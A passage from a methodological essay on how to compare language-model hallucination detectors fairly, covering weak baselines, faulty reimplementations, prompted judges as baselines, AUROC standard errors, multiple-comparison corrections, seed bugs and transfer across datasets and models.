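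The method assumes that the team draws its settings at random. Manual tuning breaks that assumption, since each choice depends on the last result. Neighbouring layers of a language model also give similar scores, so a search over 30 layers gains less than 30 independent trials would.

In other fields, gains have shrunk after fairer tuning. Lucic and colleagues (2018) found that competing designs for GANs, a family of image generators, mostly reached similar scores when each got a large enough hyperparameter search. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) studied metric learning, which trains networks to place similar images close together, and found that newer training objectives were only marginally better than old ones under equal tuning.

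A baseline can also be weak because it uses a signal crudely. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's comparison, the average log-probability of an answer's tokens scores 0.56 on HaluBench, while a small classifier trained on several statistics of those probabilities, such as their minimum and trend, scores 0.76. A paper that used only the average would overstate what activations add by up to 0.20. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that baselines built on the model's output confidence had a higher AUROC than activation probes in every model it tested above 410 million parameters. It credits probes with being able to raise a warning before the model has written anything.

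### Failed methods and failed reimplementations

Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that most established detectors perform near chance. If that is right, beating those detectors is weak evidence that a new method works well. But a detector can also score near chance because someone reimplemented it incorrectly or ran it in the wrong conditions.

The clearest case is EigenScore, which has an AUROC of 0.50 on four of Hussain and Kantarcioglu's six datasets. *The Illusion of Progress* reports averages between 0.66 and 0.75 for the same detector, depending on the model and prompt, using randomly sampled answers and judge labels. If Hussain and Kantarcioglu generated all text at temperature 0, as their appendix indicates, EigenScore would have given every answer the same score, which produces an AUROC of exactly 0.50.

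HaloScope's results vary even more. It scores 0.51 on TruthfulQA in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's comparison and about 0.6 on question answering in Li and colleagues' comparison, but 0.865 on TriviaQA in Bhatnagar and colleagues' experiments. Differences in models and questions may explain much of this range, and differences in implementation may explain some of it. If Hussain and Kantarcioglu's code matches their description, they took the score directly from HaloScope's decomposition of the activations and left out the small network that the method then trains.

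Two of Hussain and Kantarcioglu's other baselines, DoLa and ACT, come from papers on making a model's output more truthful. Hussain and Kantarcioglu adapted them into detectors themselves, so a low score is no evidence that a published detector failed. HalluShift's score of 0.31 on HaluBench is well below chance, and reversing its output would give 0.69, which is higher than the scores of MIND and HaloScope.

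The most useful check is to reproduce a result from the detector's original paper before changing anything. Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran the full set of detectors only on Llama 3.3 70B, which is newer than many of them. If a rebuilt detector matches its published score in the original setting but scores lower on a new model, the method probably doesn't transfer. If it can't match the published score in the original setting, the fault may lie in the new code or in the original paper. Running the developers' own code on the same stored answers can help show which.

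When the original setting is no longer available, researchers can use an easy test that any working detector should pass. For a detector based on sampled answers, they could mix questions that the model always gets right with questions about invented people, which it answers differently each time. A score near 0.5 on that mixture suggests a fault in the code. Looking at the detector's raw scores takes even less work, because constant values, missing values and a reversed direction are easy to see.

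### Prompted judges as the baseline to beat

For many users, the realistic alternative to a new detector is to ask a capable language model whether the answer is correct or supported. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of hallucination metric on the output of 37 language models and found that GPT-4 as a judge gave the best overall results. But none of Hussain and Kantarcioglu's 22 methods is a separate judge model. The closest is P(True), which has the answering model assess its own answer and scores 0.60 on HaluBench.

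An ordinary prompted judge would probably have done much better. *Lynx* reports 80.1% accuracy on HaluBench for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 with a prompt and no further training. For a judge that returns only pass or fail,

AUROC = (share of hallucinations failed + share of correct answers passed) / 2

For a detector that gives only yes-or-no verdicts, AUROC equals accuracy when hallucinated and correct answers are equally common. The prompted Llama would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.80 on a balanced set. Only six of the 22 methods score higher on the 500 HaluBench items that Hussain and Kantarcioglu used, and all six train on labelled answers.

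Pass-or-fail verdicts also understate how well a judge can detect hallucinations. A judge that fails 80% of hallucinations and passes 85% of correct answers has an AUROC of 0.825. If its verdicts come from an underlying degree of doubt that follows the bell curves above, ranking answers by that doubt would give 0.91. Researchers can approximate the doubt with the probability that the judge assigns to the word "fail", or with the share of "fail" verdicts over repeated runs. Comparing a probe's graded score with a judge's single verdict gives the probe an advantage unrelated to how well it detects hallucinations.

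Evidence that judges agree with people when labeling answers doesn't directly show how well they work as detectors. In Santilli and colleagues' study and in *The Illusion of Progress*, the judge that supplied the labels had the reference answer, which a detector normally lacks. The competing judge should get only the question, the answer and any source text, as the new detector does. It should also be a different model from the one that made the labels, because the two may otherwise share mistakes, which would make the judge's score too high.

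A paper needs to state the judge's exact version, its prompt and the date it was run. A company can change or withdraw the model behind a product name, and then nobody can repeat the comparison. A newer judge may also have been trained on the benchmark's answers. And judges improve without any work on hallucination detection, so a probe that beat GPT-3.5 in 2023 may lose to an ordinary judge today. An open-weight judge, such as the Qwen2.5 72B model that Santilli and colleagues used for their labels, keeps the comparison repeatable because anyone can download the same version later.

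A new detector that scores lower than a judge can still be useful if it needs less computation. Once the activations are in memory, SAPLMA takes about 0.1 seconds per answer on Llama 3.3 70B, with no further call to a language model. A paper that makes this argument should report the judge's score and running time next to its own, and do the same for a smaller, faster judge.

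## How large a difference must be to rule out chance

A new detector can beat a strong, well-tuned competitor by luck. The test set may contain questions that happen to suit it, or one training run may turn out better than another. Researchers therefore estimate how much the difference between two scores would vary if they repeated the experiment. This estimate depends on which parts of the experiment they repeat.

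| Source of variation | What a repeat would redraw | Detectors affected |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | The answers that the detectors score | All |
| Training items | The labelled answers a detector learns from | Trained ones |
| Train-test split | Which answers go to training and which to testing | All, through the test items |
| Initial weights and data order | The seed | Trained ones |
| Sampled answers | The model's answers, and any extra samples a detector compares | All |
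| Judge verdicts | The labels, if the judge model is inconsistent | All |

Using perplexity as a detector involves no training items or initial weights, so it gets the same score every time on stored answers with fixed labels. A probe's score can vary for all six reasons.

### The error from test items

Hanley and McNeil published the standard formula for this error in 1982. Let A be the AUROC, n₁ the number of hallucinated answers and n₀ the number of correct ones. The standard error (SE), which is the typical distance between the measured score and the score on an unlimited supply of similar answers, is given by

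SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁ × n₀)

with Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A). Q₁ approximates the chance that two random hallucinations both outrank one random correct answer, and Q₂ the chance that one hallucination outranks two correct answers. The formula needs these terms because every answer appears in many pairs, so the pairs aren't independent.

Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.80 on 250 hallucinations and 250 correct answers. Then Q₁ is 0.667, Q₂ is 0.711, and

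SE² = (0.16 + 249 × 0.0267 + 249 × 0.0711) / 62,500 ≈ 0.000392

The standard error is the square root of the variance, about 0.020. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of 0.80, from 0.76 to 0.84. Halving the standard error takes four times as many answers.

The standard error depends mostly on the size of the rarer class. With 50 hallucinations and 450 correct answers, the test set still has 500 items, but the standard error is 0.039. *HalluScan* compares six detectors on 600 answers from small models, with 200 answers in each of three subject areas. The hallucination rate in one area is 37 times the rate in another. Even if every answer in the worst area were hallucinated, the best area could contain at most five hallucinations. An AUROC of 0.70 on five hallucinations and 195 correct answers has a standard error of about 0.13, so a ranking of detectors in that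 area means very little.

The formula can also be used to check published intervals. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's 95% intervals averaged ±0.024, on collections of mostly about 500 items. For 500 evenly divided answers, the formula gives an interval that narrow only when the AUROC is above about 0.92, and most of their detectors scored far lower. Unless the items supplied more than one answer each or the average covers only the stronger detectors, the intervals are too narrow.

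### Two detectors on the same answers

The error of a difference is smaller when both detectors score the same answers. If the test set contains unusually hard answers, both scores fall, and the fall partly cancels when we subtract one from the other. The formula is

SE(difference)² = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂

where r is the correlation between the two detectors' errors across possible test sets. If both standard errors are 0.020, the error of the difference is 0.028 when r is 0, 0.020 when r is 0.5 and 0.0125 when r is 0.8. A lead of 0.03 is therefore 1.1, 1.5 or 2.4 standard errors. Only the last would pass the usual test, which requires about two.

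Computing r requires both detectors' scores, so readers can't recover it from two published intervals. *HalluScan* reports an AUROC of 0.688 for the best detector and 0.638 for the second-best. With an even split of the 600 answers, each standard error would be about 0.022. The lead of 0.050 would then be 1.6 standard errors if r were 0 and 2.3 if r were 0.5, so whether the lead is significant depends on r.

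For the same reason, two detectors can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. Intervals of 0.80 ± 0.04 and 0.77 ± 0.04 overlap, but if r is 0.8, the interval for the difference is about 0.005 to 0.055, which excludes zero.

DeLong's test, from 1988, estimates the error of the difference directly from the scores. It starts by giving each answer a share. For a hallucination, this is the share of correct answers it outranks. For a correct answer, it is the share of hallucinations that outrank it. In the five-answer example used earlier to explain AUROC, the hallucinations scored 0.9 and 0.4 and the correct answers 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The hallucinations' shares are 1 and 2/3, and the correct answers' shares are 1/2, 1 and 1. Both lists average 5/6, which is the AUROC. Dividing the variance of each list by its length and adding the results gives

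SE² = 0.056/2 + 0.083/3 ≈ 0.056

so the standard error is 0.24, which is what we should expect from five answers. To compare two detectors, researchers subtract one detector's share from the other's for each answer and apply the same calculation to the differences.

The paired bootstrap reaches much the same result by simulation:

1. Draw answers at random from the test set, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original. Some answers will appear twice or more and others not at all.
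2. Compute both detectors' AUROCs on this set and subtract.
3. Repeat a few thousand times.
4. Take the range that holds the middle 95% of the differences.

The detectors must share each resampled set. If a program resamples separately for each detector, r becomes 0 and the interval is usually too wide.

#### Answers that come in groups

Both methods assume that answers are independent, but many test sets contain several answers to one question. The lie-detection experiment by Goyal and colleagues has about 1,600 test transcripts per language model, but they concern only about 140 statements. If a probe finds one statement easy, it will tend to do well on all twelve or so transcripts about it. When groups have m members and the correlation within a group is ρ, the variance of an average grows by a factor of

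1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 12 transcripts per statement and a ρ of 0.2, the factor is 3.2, so the true standard error is 1.8 times the naive one. The formula is exact for averages but a rough guide for AUROC. A bootstrap should resample whole questions, with all their answers. The same applies to *HalluScan*, because its 600 answers come from four models answering the same 150 questions.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied this and related advice to language model benchmarks. He reported that on some popular benchmarks, the standard error that accounts for groups of related questions is more than three times the naive one. He also recommended paired comparisons and sampling several answers per question to reduce the noise from generation. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) later argued that the usual normal approximation gives intervals that are too narrow when a benchmark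 has fewer than a few hundred items, as many hallucination test sets do.

### What a bootstrap over test items leaves out

A bootstrap over test items keeps the trained probes, the model's answers and the labels fixed, so its interval only shows whether one trained probe would beat another on similar questions. Papers usually make the broader claim that one *method* beats another, which should also hold for probes trained on other examples or with other seeds.

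Resampling the answers also doesn't account for errors in the labels. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-4o-mini labels each answer, and resampling reuses those labels. Running GPT-4o-mini several times on each answer would show how often its labels change, but it wouldn't reveal mistakes that the model makes every time.

Goyal and colleagues measured two of the missing sources separately. They trained each probe 64 times, pairing each of eight random data draws with each of eight seeds for the probe's initial weights and training noise. Each draw changed both the training transcripts and the test statements. Over 1,120 combinations of model, access, data size and probe size, the median standard deviation of AUROC was 0.0081 across probe seeds and, after averaging over the seeds within each draw, 0.0071 across data draws. Neither source is small enough to ignore, though the figures for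 hallucination may differ because these probes detect lies told on instruction.

It would be easy to treat the 64 runs as 64 independent results. They aren't, because the eight runs within one draw share the same data. The correct calculation first averages the runs within each draw and then works with the eight averages. With the median figures, the 95% interval is

±2.36 × 0.0071 / √8 ≈ ±0.006

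The multiplier is 2.36 instead of the usual 1.96 because eight values give only a rough estimate of their spread. Counting all 64 runs as independent would give about ±0.0025. Goyal and colleagues found that this shortcut narrows the interval by a median factor of 2.1. Training more seeds on the same data would narrow the shortcut's interval further without adding evidence about other data.

The same figures show that a single run establishes little. One run with new data and a new seed varies by about 0.010, and the difference between two unrelated runs varies by about 0.015. If researchers train the old probe and the new one once each, a lead of 0.02 is well within the range of chance. Results for small probes trained on little data vary much more. The least stable, a tiny probe trained on 100 transcripts from Qwen 2.5 72B, had a standard deviation of 0.131 across seeds.

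Goyal and colleagues' contour plots, unlike their tables and line plots, show the best of the 64 runs on the test set. If the runs were independent, the best would exceed the average by about 0.02 for a typical setting and by far more for an unstable one. The averages are therefore better for comparing settings.

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) measured how the choice of data, the initial weights and the tuning of hyperparameters each affect results on five deep-learning tasks, and concluded that all of them matter. They recommended changing as many sources of variation as possible in every run. Ten runs that change the data split, the seed and the data order together are more informative than ten runs that change only the seed, and they take about the same amount of compute.

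### Three runs and a p-value

Gautam, Talreja and Jha (2026), in *The Energy of Falsehood*, report a gain small enough that chance has to be considered. Their detector adds noise to a claim, then reconstructs it with a diffusion model trained to restore text from noise. They expect the reconstruction to preserve a true claim but change a false one toward something true. A second model scores how strongly the reconstruction contradicts the original. The final score averages this contradiction score with the confidence of a simple baseline that judges the claim directly.

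On 500 true and 500 false claims from the FEVER dataset, the combined detector has an AUROC of 0.725 ± 0.007, and the baseline alone has 0.710 ± 0.008. The figures after ± are standard deviations over three runs. The paper reports a paired t-test with t = 3.87 and p = 0.007, and calls the gain significant. (A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good.)

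A paired t-test divides the average difference by its standard error:

t = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √n)

The p-value depends on t and on n, the number of pairs. The paper doesn't state what it paired. If the pairs are the three runs, t = 3.87 gives p = 0.061, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. If they are the 1,000 claims, p is about 0.0001. A p-value of 0.007 would need seven or eight pairs, but the experiment has no set of seven or eight items to pair.

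The paper's other tests don't help. It reports t = 4.21 for the combined detector against the diffusion signal alone. The average difference is 0.085, and the standard deviations over three runs are 0.007 and 0.011. The standard deviation of the differences can't exceed the sum of these two, 0.018, so a test on paired runs would give a t of at least 8.2. The reported test therefore can't have compared the three pairs of scores in the table.

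The baseline's spread is also puzzling, because the baseline is an existing model that Gautam and colleagues don't train. On the same 1,000 claims, it should score exactly the same in every run. Its standard deviation of 0.008 suggests that each run drew different claims, but the paper doesn't describe this.

With 1,000 claims, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.016 by the Hanley–McNeil formula. Half of the combined score is the baseline's score, so the two detectors' errors should be strongly correlated. If the correlation is 0.8, the lead of 0.015 is 1.5 standard errors of the difference, and if it is 0.9, the lead is 2.1. The gain may be real, and a paired bootstrap on the existing scores would take minutes to run, but it wouldn't correct for the choice of settings. Gautam and colleagues tested five noise levels, and at the other four the detector scored between 0.612 and 0.682,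 below the baseline's 0.710. They mention validation data for choosing settings, but they list only a training set and test sets. If they chose the noise level on the test claims, the significance test would overstate the evidence.

### Nineteen comparisons and one threshold

A paper that makes many comparisons is likely to find some differences by chance. If 19 new methods are all exactly as good as the old one and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 0.05 level is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons, which here gives 0.05/19, or 0.0026.

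Li applied this correction when comparing plain DPO with 19 other versions. The largest lead was ORPO's 4.12 points over five seeds, with standard deviations of 0.60 for ORPO and 2.27 for plain DPO. Li used Welch's test, which allows the two spreads to differ:

t = 4.12 / √(0.60²/5 + 2.27²/5) ≈ 3.9

This gives p = 0.013, which passes at 0.05 and fails at 0.0026. Li therefore calls the gains negligible and recommends plain DPO.

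That conclusion doesn't follow, because failing to rule out chance doesn't show that the gain is negligible. An ordinary 95% interval for ORPO's lead runs from about 1.3 to 6.9 points. With the corrected threshold, it widens to about −2 to 10 points, which includes both zero and gains large enough to matter in practice. To show that a gain is negligible, the whole interval must lie within a range agreed to be negligible, such as ±1 point, and this one is far too wide.

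The study was unlikely to detect moderate gains. *Power* is the probability that a test detects an effect that exists. Li states that five seeds provide 80% power for an effect of 0.8 standard deviations. But by the standard calculation, five runs per group give only about 20% power for that effect at the 0.05 threshold, and reaching 80% would take 26 runs per group. At the corrected threshold, five runs per group reach 80% power only for effects of about 3.4 standard deviations, or roughly 7 points of accuracy if the standard deviation between runs is 2 points.

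Bonferroni is also the strictest common correction. It limits the chance of even one false finding, which suits a paper that will recommend a single winner. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false findings among all findings. It sorts the p-values, compares the k-th smallest with k/19 of the chosen limit, and accepts every result up to the largest p-value that is no higher than its threshold. With a limit of 10%, the fourth-smallest p-value in Li's table, 0.0204, is just below its threshold of 0.0211. ORPO and the DPO variant DPOP would then count as better than plain DPO, and AlphaPO and SimPO as worse. With a limit of 5%, only SimPO's deficit remains. More runs are needed when a result changes this much with the choice of correction.

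All 19 comparisons also share the same five runs of plain DPO. If those runs scored low by chance, every other version looks better than it is. The baseline's spread matters as much as its average. In a separate set of three runs, plain DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 0.75 points. If that were its true spread, ORPO's lead would be more than nine standard errors and easily pass the corrected threshold.

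#### When different seeds give the same run

Li discovered after the first experiments that changing the seed had no effect. In distributed training, a component called a sampler decides the order in which a model sees its examples. The sampler in PyTorch, the software library that Li used, has its own seed, which is 0 unless the programmer sets it. Li's code passed the chosen seed to other parts of the program but not to the sampler. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and saw the same examples in the same order, so DPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored exactly 51.18% with all three seeds.

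Such a fault makes results look perfectly stable. The standard deviation is zero, so even a trivial difference between two methods would appear infinitely significant. After correcting the code, Li retrained five algorithms with three seeds each:

| Algorithm | Before the correction | After: average | After: lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on correct solutions | 54.66 | 54.36 | 53.90 to 55.19 |
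| IPO | 52.39 | 52.24 | 52.01 to 52.54 |
| KTO | 51.71 | 51.15 | 48.90 to 53.22 |
| DPO | 51.18 | 49.08 | 48.22 to 49.58 |
| SimPO | 43.44 | 38.67 | 36.85 to 41.09 |

The five averages are in the same order as before. But the original scores of DPO and SimPO are higher than all three of their new scores, so the "stable" results for these two algorithms were high by chance. The gap between SimPO and DPO grew from 7.7 to 10.4 points.

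The comparison of 20 versions may not include the correction. Li reports that 12 of them ended training with exactly the same loss for all five seeds and attributes this to the sampler. Those versions should have had identical accuracy in all five runs, since the evaluation always chose the most probable token. But the table lists a standard deviation of at least 0.60 points for every version. The p-values above depend on this variation, which remains unexplained.

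Before starting the remaining runs, researchers can check that the seed is working by comparing the final losses or weights of two runs with different seeds. If they match to the last digit, the seed isn't working.

Even when random seeds work as intended, varying them doesn't measure the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test problems. All of Li's runs answered the same 1,319 problems, and at 50% accuracy a score on that many problems has a standard error of 1.4 points. The significance tests therefore compare the algorithms only on these problems, and a difference of a point or two might not hold on a new set of the same kind.

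### Thirty test items in five folds

On small datasets, the way researchers combine cross-validation results can also affect a ranking. In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the data into five parts, train a detector on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served as the test set. They can then average the AUROCs from the five folds, or pool all the scores and compute one AUROC. The two results can differ because only pooling compares answers from different folds.

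Suppose two folds each contain two hallucinations and two correct answers. Detector A ranks both folds perfectly, but the version trained for the first fold gives higher scores overall than the version trained for the second. Detector B makes one ranking mistake in the first fold but scores both folds on the same scale.

| | Fold 1: hallucinated | Fold 1: correct | Fold 2: hallucinated | Fold 2: correct | Average of folds | Pooled |
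|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Detector B | 0.9, 0.55 | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

Detector A leads by 0.12 when we average across folds but trails by 0.19 when we pool them. Pooling penalizes trained detectors for shifts in scale between folds, which wouldn't matter to a user who trains one detector and keeps it. Averaging avoids this penalty but leaves out most of the pairs.

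Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) used both in *From Tokens to Semantics*. They compared 13 detectors that need only a model's text and token probabilities, on seven datasets and four models. Their main tables average the results across folds, but their confidence intervals come from pooled scores, so the intervals describe a slightly different quantity from the scores in the tables.

The choice matters most for their smallest dataset, 30 long-text questions about regulatory filings. With GPT-5.4 as the answering model, two detectors tie for first with an AUROC of 0.725, and the next has 0.685. Each of the five folds contains six answers, and the reported scores are possible only if the rarer class has one or two answers per fold. In a fold with one such answer, AUROC compares it with each of the other five. Reversing one of those comparisons changes the five-fold average by 0.04, which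 equals the lead over third place. Even if the 30 answers were evenly divided between the two classes, a pooled AUROC of 0.725 would have a standard error of about 0.09.

The other six datasets have between 154 and 200 questions, so their standard errors are typically about 0.04. Pawar and colleagues acknowledge that the leader's interval overlaps at least one competitor's on every dataset and that close rankings are inconclusive. They also report how many hallucinations each detector catches when it may wrongly flag only 1% of correct answers. With 100 correct answers, that limit allows one false alarm, so a single unusual answer can determine the result.

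In five-fold cross-validation, dividing the standard deviation of the five scores by √5 usually gives too small a standard error. Any two of the training sets share three quarters of their examples, so the scores aren't independent.

### How many answers and runs a gain needs

The same formulas also help plan a comparison. For 80% power at the 0.05 threshold, the true gain has to be about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. The table applies this to an AUROC of about 0.80 and a test set with equal numbers of hallucinated and correct answers. The last column gives a separate requirement for trained detectors, assuming that the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.015, an estimate from the lie-detection probes.

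| True gain in AUROC | Answers, r = 0.5 | Answers, r = 0.8 | Answers, r = 0.9 | Runs of each method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 600 | 250 | 120 | 3 |
| 0.02 | 3,800 | 1,500 | 770 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 15,000 | 6,100 | 3,100 | 20 |

These numbers are minimums, because uneven classes, several answers per question and corrections for multiple comparisons all raise them. Training both methods on the same splits can lower the number of runs needed, because some of the variation then cancels, as it does for shared test answers. Bouthillier and colleagues reach a figure of the same order. They suggest treating one method as meaningfully better if it wins at least 75% of paired runs, and detecting that reliably takes 29 pairs.

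With 817 questions, TruthfulQA can support a claimed gain of 0.02 only if the two detectors' errors are almost perfectly correlated. It can't support a gain of 0.01. Many published gains are in this range.

More runs can't make up for too few answers. Suppose the test answers contribute a standard error of 0.0125 to a difference and single runs vary by 0.015. Averaging five runs gives a total standard error of 0.014, and averaging fifty lowers it only to 0.013, because every run uses the same answers.

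Cost is a weak reason to skip repeat runs for detectors, because probes are small. Goyal and colleagues fitted 71,680 of them for their lie-detection experiment. The dispute over cost is about methods that retrain a whole language model. Li's 100 runs with 20 versions of DPO took about 30 hours of time on a GPU (the processor used for training), or about $90 at the price Li gives. Detecting an effect of 0.8 standard deviations at the corrected threshold would take about 50 runs per version, or roughly $900 in total. For the 7-billion-parameter model, where one run takes about six hours, the same design would cost around $18,000. For the largest models, even a second run may be too expensive.

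Researchers who train large models can fairly object that if 20 runs were required, only a handful of companies, or nobody, could produce evidence about such models. They can also point out that a very large gain doesn't need many runs. But a single run isn't more informative because it is expensive. I think much of the disagreement goes away if papers separate two claims. The first is that one existing model hallucinates less than another, which enough test questions can establish with one training run per model. The second is that a training method reduces hallucination, and one run is weak evidence for this because the claim is about models that nobody has trained yet.

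A compromise is to measure the spread between runs on a small model and assume it applies to the large one. Li's results show why this is risky. At 1.5 billion parameters, three runs of DPO stayed within 1.4 points of one another, while at 3 billion, two runs scored 16.45% and 12.43%. Li takes this as a sign that training may be less stable at the larger size, although two runs are too few to tell. A team using the smaller model's spread would have treated a 4-point gap between two methods as a clear win, even though two runs of the same method can differ by that much.

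## Whether a gain must hold on other datasets and models

A gain can be too large to be due to chance and still appear on only one dataset. Researchers usually train a detector on one part of a dataset and test it on the rest, so the training and test data share a style of question, a source of answers and a labelling rule. A flexible new detector may score higher than an older one because it learns these shared features better, even if it is no better at recognizing false answers elsewhere. Testing both detectors on a dataset that neither was trained on removes most of that advantage.

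Here are some invented AUROCs for two methods and two datasets, A and B:

| | Old method | New method | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on A, tested on A | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.07 |
| Trained on A, tested on B | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Trained on B, tested on B | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.07 |

The new method's lead nearly disappears in the second row, so most of it depends on having labels from the same source as the test answers. The lead returns in the third row, which means the new method makes better use of such labels wherever they are available. If both methods had scored 0.74 in the third row, that would mean the original lead came from something specific to A.

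### A transfer table

Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained their DRIFT probe on each of their six collections and tested each version on all six, with activations from Llama 3.3 70B. These are the AUROCs on the two collections they treat as live-generation benchmarks:

| Trained on | Tested on HaluBench | Tested on RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| HaluBench | 0.804 | 0.522 |
| HaluEval | 0.725 | 0.507 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.586 | 0.522 |
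| Legal questions | 0.346 | 0.464 |
| MedHallu | 0.327 | 0.507 |
| RAGTruth | 0.307 | 0.437 |

The probe trained on HaluBench scores 0.804 on HaluBench but only 0.522 on RAGTruth. Unfamiliarity with RAGTruth can't explain the drop, because the probe trained on RAGTruth itself scores only 0.437 there. Comparing probes with different training data on one test set is more informative, because the test answers stay the same. On HaluBench, the score is 0.079 lower when the probe is trained on HaluEval instead of HaluBench, and 0.218 lower when it is trained on TruthfulQA. The first drop is probably small because about two thirds of HaluBench comes from HaluEval.

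Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that probes transfer well between benchmarks of the same format and fail across formats. Their example of good transfer is an AUROC of 0.725 from HaluEval to HaluBench, but they classify HaluEval as a supplied-answer benchmark and HaluBench as a live one in their table, so this example crosses formats. The average AUROC is only 0.52 across the 12 pairings of different supplied-answer collections, and the two pairings of live collections score 0.31 and 0.52.

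The MedHallu probe's score of 0.327 also indicates that it learned something relevant to HaluBench, since a probe that had learned nothing relevant would score about 0.5. Reversing the MedHallu probe's output would give 0.673. One possible cause is a surface feature, such as length, that occurs with hallucinations in one dataset and with correct answers in the other. HaluBench's wording separates its two classes well enough for the text-only control to score 0.77, so a probe that responds to that wording can score far from 0.5 in either direction.

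All six own-dataset scores are lower than DRIFT's main results. The score is 0.804 instead of 0.915 on HaluBench, 0.595 instead of 0.729 on TruthfulQA, and 0.640 instead of 0.96 on HaluEval. DRIFT does not explain the difference. The transfer test may have used answers that the model wrote itself, which would explain the HaluEval score but not the others. The penalty on large weights may also differ, because the methods section describes tuning it but the appendix gives one fixed value. A different penalty could hurt a probe with 49,164 inputs and about 400 training examples, though HaluEval's drop of 0.32 seems too large for that. A smaller training set probably doesn't explain the HaluBench score, because performance there was flat from 20 examples upward. The TruthfulQA score is also lower than the 0.611 from a single layer at 20% depth in the layer ablation. The transfer test probably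 used a different probe or different data.

The table may also contain copying errors. The probes trained on HaluBench and TruthfulQA have the same scores to within 0.001 on four of the six test collections, including 0.522 on RAGTruth, yet they differ by 0.218 on HaluBench. Two separately trained probes are very unlikely to agree so closely. The table's results need to be rerun before anyone relies on the 0.522.

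### Conflicting results on new datasets

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that none of the detectors it tested beat random guessing on data from a new source. On data from the same source as the training data, simple linear probes often beat the best published detectors.

*TriLens* (2026) reports more favourable results. Its detector measures how uncertain a model's next-word prediction would be if the model stopped at each layer. The researchers trained three detectors on each of four benchmarks and tested them on all four.

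| Detector | Mean AUROC, same benchmark | Mean AUROC, other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| TriLens | 0.907 | 0.848 |
| ICR | 0.825 | 0.738 |
| SAPLMA | 0.778 | 0.678 |

TriLens leads ICR by 0.082 on familiar benchmarks and by 0.110 on new ones. If the lead came from familiarity, it should have shrunk on the new benchmarks, so this is good evidence that the gain doesn't depend on labels from the test set's source. However, TriLens's developers made this comparison themselves. The benchmarks named in the paper's transfer analysis (SQuAD2, HaluEval and TriviaQA) are also similar, since all three include factual questions. Transfer between them is an easier test than transfer to summaries or computer code.

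The size of the drop can mislead on its own, because a detector that guesses on every dataset has no drop at all. *ICR Probe* (2025), which introduced the ICR detector, reports that its AUROC fell by 8.61% on average on a new dataset, compared with 10.18% for SAPLMA, and presents this as a sign of robustness. ICR's low scores in the comparison by Li and colleagues cast doubt on its higher starting score. They don't test the claim about transfer, because the main results in that comparison use training and test answers from the same dataset.

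Transfer also varies with the answering model. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) fitted a detector on TriviaQA and applied it unchanged to DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset. The AUROC was 0.852 for Mistral and 0.705 for Qwen, and the reported average of 0.722 implies about 0.61 for Llama. Testing only Mistral would make the method look much better than testing only Llama.

Another common test trains a detector on all but one dataset and tests it on the one left out. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A et al., 2026) did this with three sets of factual questions and found an average AUROC of 0.748, compared with 0.793 when the detector was trained and tested on the same dataset. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) ran the same test on two detectors, a teacher and a student. The student did well on answers from the model it was trained on, but trailed the teacher by up to 0.399 on a dataset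 left out of training.

### What "works on other models" can mean

*CHORD* (2026) trained three kinds of detector on the activations of one 8-billion-parameter model and applied them to those of two other models. All three did well on the model they were trained on but performed close to chance on the others, although the training data mixed seven benchmarks.

A probe's failure to transfer from one model to another is weak evidence against the detector. Separately trained networks need not store the same information in the same positions, even if they have the same number of positions. The weights of a probe trained on Llama are therefore close to arbitrary for Qwen, whether the probe learned to detect falsehood or only a style of wording. Retraining the same kind of probe on each model is a fairer test of the method.

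Another test keeps the same model reading the text and changes which model writes it. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* reports that its probes also detect hallucinations in other models' text, and that probes on larger models do better regardless of which model wrote the text. On RAGTruth, a single probe from *Grounding Probes* scores between 0.858 and 0.934 on answers from six models. Its training data included examples from all six, but leaving out one model's examples made no detectable difference in two of the three ways this was tested. These results don't conflict with *CHORD*'s, because the probe always reads activations from the model it was trained on.

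Even with retraining, the order of two methods can vary between models. DRIFT and SAPLMA tied on HaluBench when averaged over Hussain and Kantarcioglu's 12 models, but DRIFT was ahead by 0.025 on Qwen3 32B and behind by 0.022 on Gemma 3 12B. A paper that tested only Qwen3 32B could have reported a small gain for DRIFT, and a paper that tested only Gemma 3 12B could have reported a small loss. Some of this variation may be chance, but the ranking of the training algorithms reversed between two model sizes in other research, which suggests that the order of methods can really change.

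### A different mix of errors

A detector's AUROC can also change between models because the models make different kinds of mistakes. Darshan and colleagues asked four models each question three times and counted a question as hallucinated if none of the three answers contained the correct one. They call the error a Ghost if more than half of the answers give the same wrong answer, and Flickering otherwise. For example, it is a Ghost if a model answers "baseball" all three times when asked which sport a footballer plays, and Flickering if it names three different wrong composers for the same film.

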